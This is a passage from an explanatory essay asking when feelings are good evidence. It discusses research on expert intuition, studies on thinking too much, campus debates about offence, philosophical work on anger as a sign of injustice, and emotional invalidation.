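2. The person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. A developing infection produces early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then taught these cues to new nurses.

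A stock trader gets plenty of practice and quick feedback but doesn't meet the first condition. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. The trader may feel as sure as the nurse does, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and that people can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels.

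Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

Even experts may have good intuitions about only part of their work. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that lists people who select staff among the professionals who judge poorly despite their experience. A recruiter's bad feeling about a candidate therefore deserves less trust than the nurse's about a baby.

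A hospital that ignored any worry a nurse couldn't explain would have missed some sick babies, which is a good reason not to demand an explanation for every feeling before taking it seriously. But this doesn't show that feeling something makes it true. We trust the nurse's worries, as we trust a blood test, because they have often been right.

### Can people think too much?

Someone who sets a feeling aside and looks for reasons may end up relying on bad ones. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts'. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55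 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong things. A student might notice that a jam is chunky, because that is easy to put into words, and then decide that chunkiness matters to her. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that people who gave reasons chose different posters from people who did not, and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

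The jam study may have partly tested memory. Most students tasted all five jams before giving their reasons, so they may have mixed the jams up. According to the MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few to show whether memory made the difference.

An independent study, John McMackin and Paul Slovic's *When does explicit reasoning impair decision making?* (2000), suggests that the effect depends on the task. Giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at estimating unknown quantities. The jam study still needs a large, direct replication.

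People often confuse this claim with a bolder one that has replicated poorly. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them. In one experiment, people read about four cars, with the facts appearing one at a time in random order. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about their choice. But in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had spent time thinking about it. The people who deliberated in these experiments also had to work from memory, whereas someone buying a real car can write the facts down and compare them.

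In the jam and poster studies, people were judging what they liked, and a feeling is relevant to that. A feeling could likewise help the employee judge whether she wants to stay in her job, but not whether the company wants to keep her. The studies therefore show that poor reasons can be a worse guide than a feeling, but only when the question is largely about how the person feels.

### Is offence proof of harm?

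Institutions also have to decide how to respond to people's feelings. Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer who campaigns for free speech on American campuses, learned about emotional reasoning in cognitive therapy, which helped him through depression. He and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argue in *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a 2015 essay that they expanded into a book in 2018, that universities were teaching students the habits of thought that therapists try to correct.

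Lukianoff and Haidt argue that people who call a remark offensive are reporting how they feel, but also accusing the speaker of doing something wrong. They say that universities increasingly treat the feeling as enough to prove the accusation. For example, they criticise federal guidance from 2013 that counted speech as sexual harassment if it was "unwelcome", even if a reasonable person would not find it offensive. They conclude that students who learn to treat their feelings as proof will become more anxious and quicker to take offence.

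One of their examples shows why feeling offended can't by itself settle such a dispute. Asian American students at Brandeis University put up a display of remarks they considered subtly racist. Other Asian American students felt that the display itself was offensive, and the organisers took it down. If offence proved wrongdoing, both the remarks and the display criticising them would have been wrong. That could be true, but the university could only have found out by examining the display's content and purpose.

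Still, "harm" is a less clear example than "danger". Feeling hurt can be part of being hurt by a remark, just as being sad is feeling sad. A student who is humiliated in front of a class has suffered something real, and nobody needs further evidence of that. But the feeling doesn't show that someone has wronged them, since a student who gets a fair but low mark may feel just as hurt.

There is less evidence that universities cause the habit. For *Correlates of "Coddling"* (2022), Jared Celniker and colleagues surveyed 786 students and found that those who reported more distorted thinking were more likely to believe that words can harm people and to support warnings about upsetting material. That fits the argument, but anxious students may want more protection whatever their university teaches. A better test would compare universities with different policies, measuring how much students reason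 from their feelings when they arrive and again a few years later. The prediction about anxiety is also uncertain, because emotional reasoning did not predict later anxiety among Berle and Moulds's students.

### Anger as a first sign of a wrong

In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that people in subordinate positions often have *outlaw emotions*, feelings that the people around them consider inappropriate. Someone may feel angry at a racist joke that everyone else finds funny, or afraid at sexual banter that she is supposed to find flattering. Jaggar thinks that by reflecting on such a feeling rather than setting it aside, a person may realise that their situation is cruel or unjust before they can explain what is wrong.

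The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses the case of Carmita Wood in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s, where a professor repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures. She became ill from the stress and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to describe her reason for leaving and gave "personal reasons", so the office refused her claim. Wood later met with other women who had had similar experiences, and they adopted the term "sexual harassment". If she had dismissed her distress because she had no name for its cause, she would have ignored one of her best clues that something was wrong.

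Feelings are especially useful in such cases because other evidence is scarce. An employer keeps no record of a kind of wrong that it doesn't recognise, and witnesses may see nothing unusual. But people in any position can be angry without having been wronged. Someone who has often met the same kind of slight has had practice in recognising it, but seldom finds out whether they were right, because people rarely admit that they meant to belittle someone. Jaggar accepts this limit, writing that emotions are "epistemologically indispensable" but "not epistemologically indisputable", meaning that we need them to gain knowledge but they can be wrong.

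Her argument therefore counts against ignoring anger, but not against questioning it. Lukianoff and Haidt could agree, since they object to treating anger as proof. The harder disagreement is about what an institution should do before it knows the facts. It will punish some innocent people if it takes every complaint as proven, but it will miss wrongs like the one Wood suffered if it demands full evidence before investigating.

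### "You're being emotional"

People can also use the difference between feelings and facts to avoid answering a complaint. In *A Note on Anger* (1983), the philosopher Marilyn Frye describes a woman who got angry when a garage attendant interfered with the carburettor she had adjusted on her car. He called her a "crazy bitch". Frye points out that he had changed the subject from what he did to the car to whether she was sane.

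Some people are more likely than others to be treated this way. In *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?* (2008), Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann found that people gave angry professional women lower status than angry professional men. Participants tended to attribute a woman's anger to her character and a man's to his circumstances. The difference in status disappeared when they learned of an outside cause for the woman's anger.

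"You're being emotional" is usually a poor argument against a complaint, even when it is true. Suppose the employee is visibly angry when she complains that her manager mocks her in front of colleagues. She would probably be angry if he had mocked her, so her anger is no reason to doubt that he did. Anyone who rejects the complaint because she is angry is judging the manager's conduct by a feeling, which is the mistake they accuse her of making. Applying "feelings are not facts" properly here would mean finding out what the manager said.

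### Acknowledging a feeling without accepting its claim

Psychologists use the term *emotional invalidation* for treating another person's feelings as wrong, silly or unimportant. Marsha Linehan thinks that growing up with a lot of it can make strong emotions harder to manage.

In *The Impact of Validating and Invalidating Responses on Emotional Reactivity* (2011), Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti tested the immediate effects of dismissing someone's feelings. Sixty students did stressful tasks and told an experimenter how they felt. The experimenter told some that their feelings were understandable and others that there was no need to feel that way. The second group felt worse and had stronger bodily signs of stress. This suggests that telling people not to feel something can strengthen the feeling, though the kind replies may also have calmed the first group.

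Evidence about lasting harm is weaker. In *Childhood emotional invalidation and adult psychological distress* (2003), Elizabeth Krause and colleagues found that adults who remembered more invalidation from childhood were more distressed. But distressed people may remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

Someone can accept that another person's feeling is real and understandable without agreeing with the claim that comes with it. The table shows four things a friend might say to the employee the evening before her meeting.

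| What the friend says | The feeling | The claim that she will be dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be silly, you'll be fine." | Dismissed | Rejected without evidence |
| "You're right, they must be getting rid of you." | Accepted | Accepted without evidence |
| "I'm sorry you feel that way." | Acknowledged | Ignored |
| "No wonder you're dreading it, when they won't say what it's about. What happened at the last few meetings like this?" | Accepted | Left open until they have looked at the evidence |

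The third reply may do little harm from a friend, but it would be a bad response to a complaint. If the employee reports that her manager mocks her and the personnel office says only that it is sorry she is upset, the office has politely acknowledged her feeling but done nothing to find out whether she is right.
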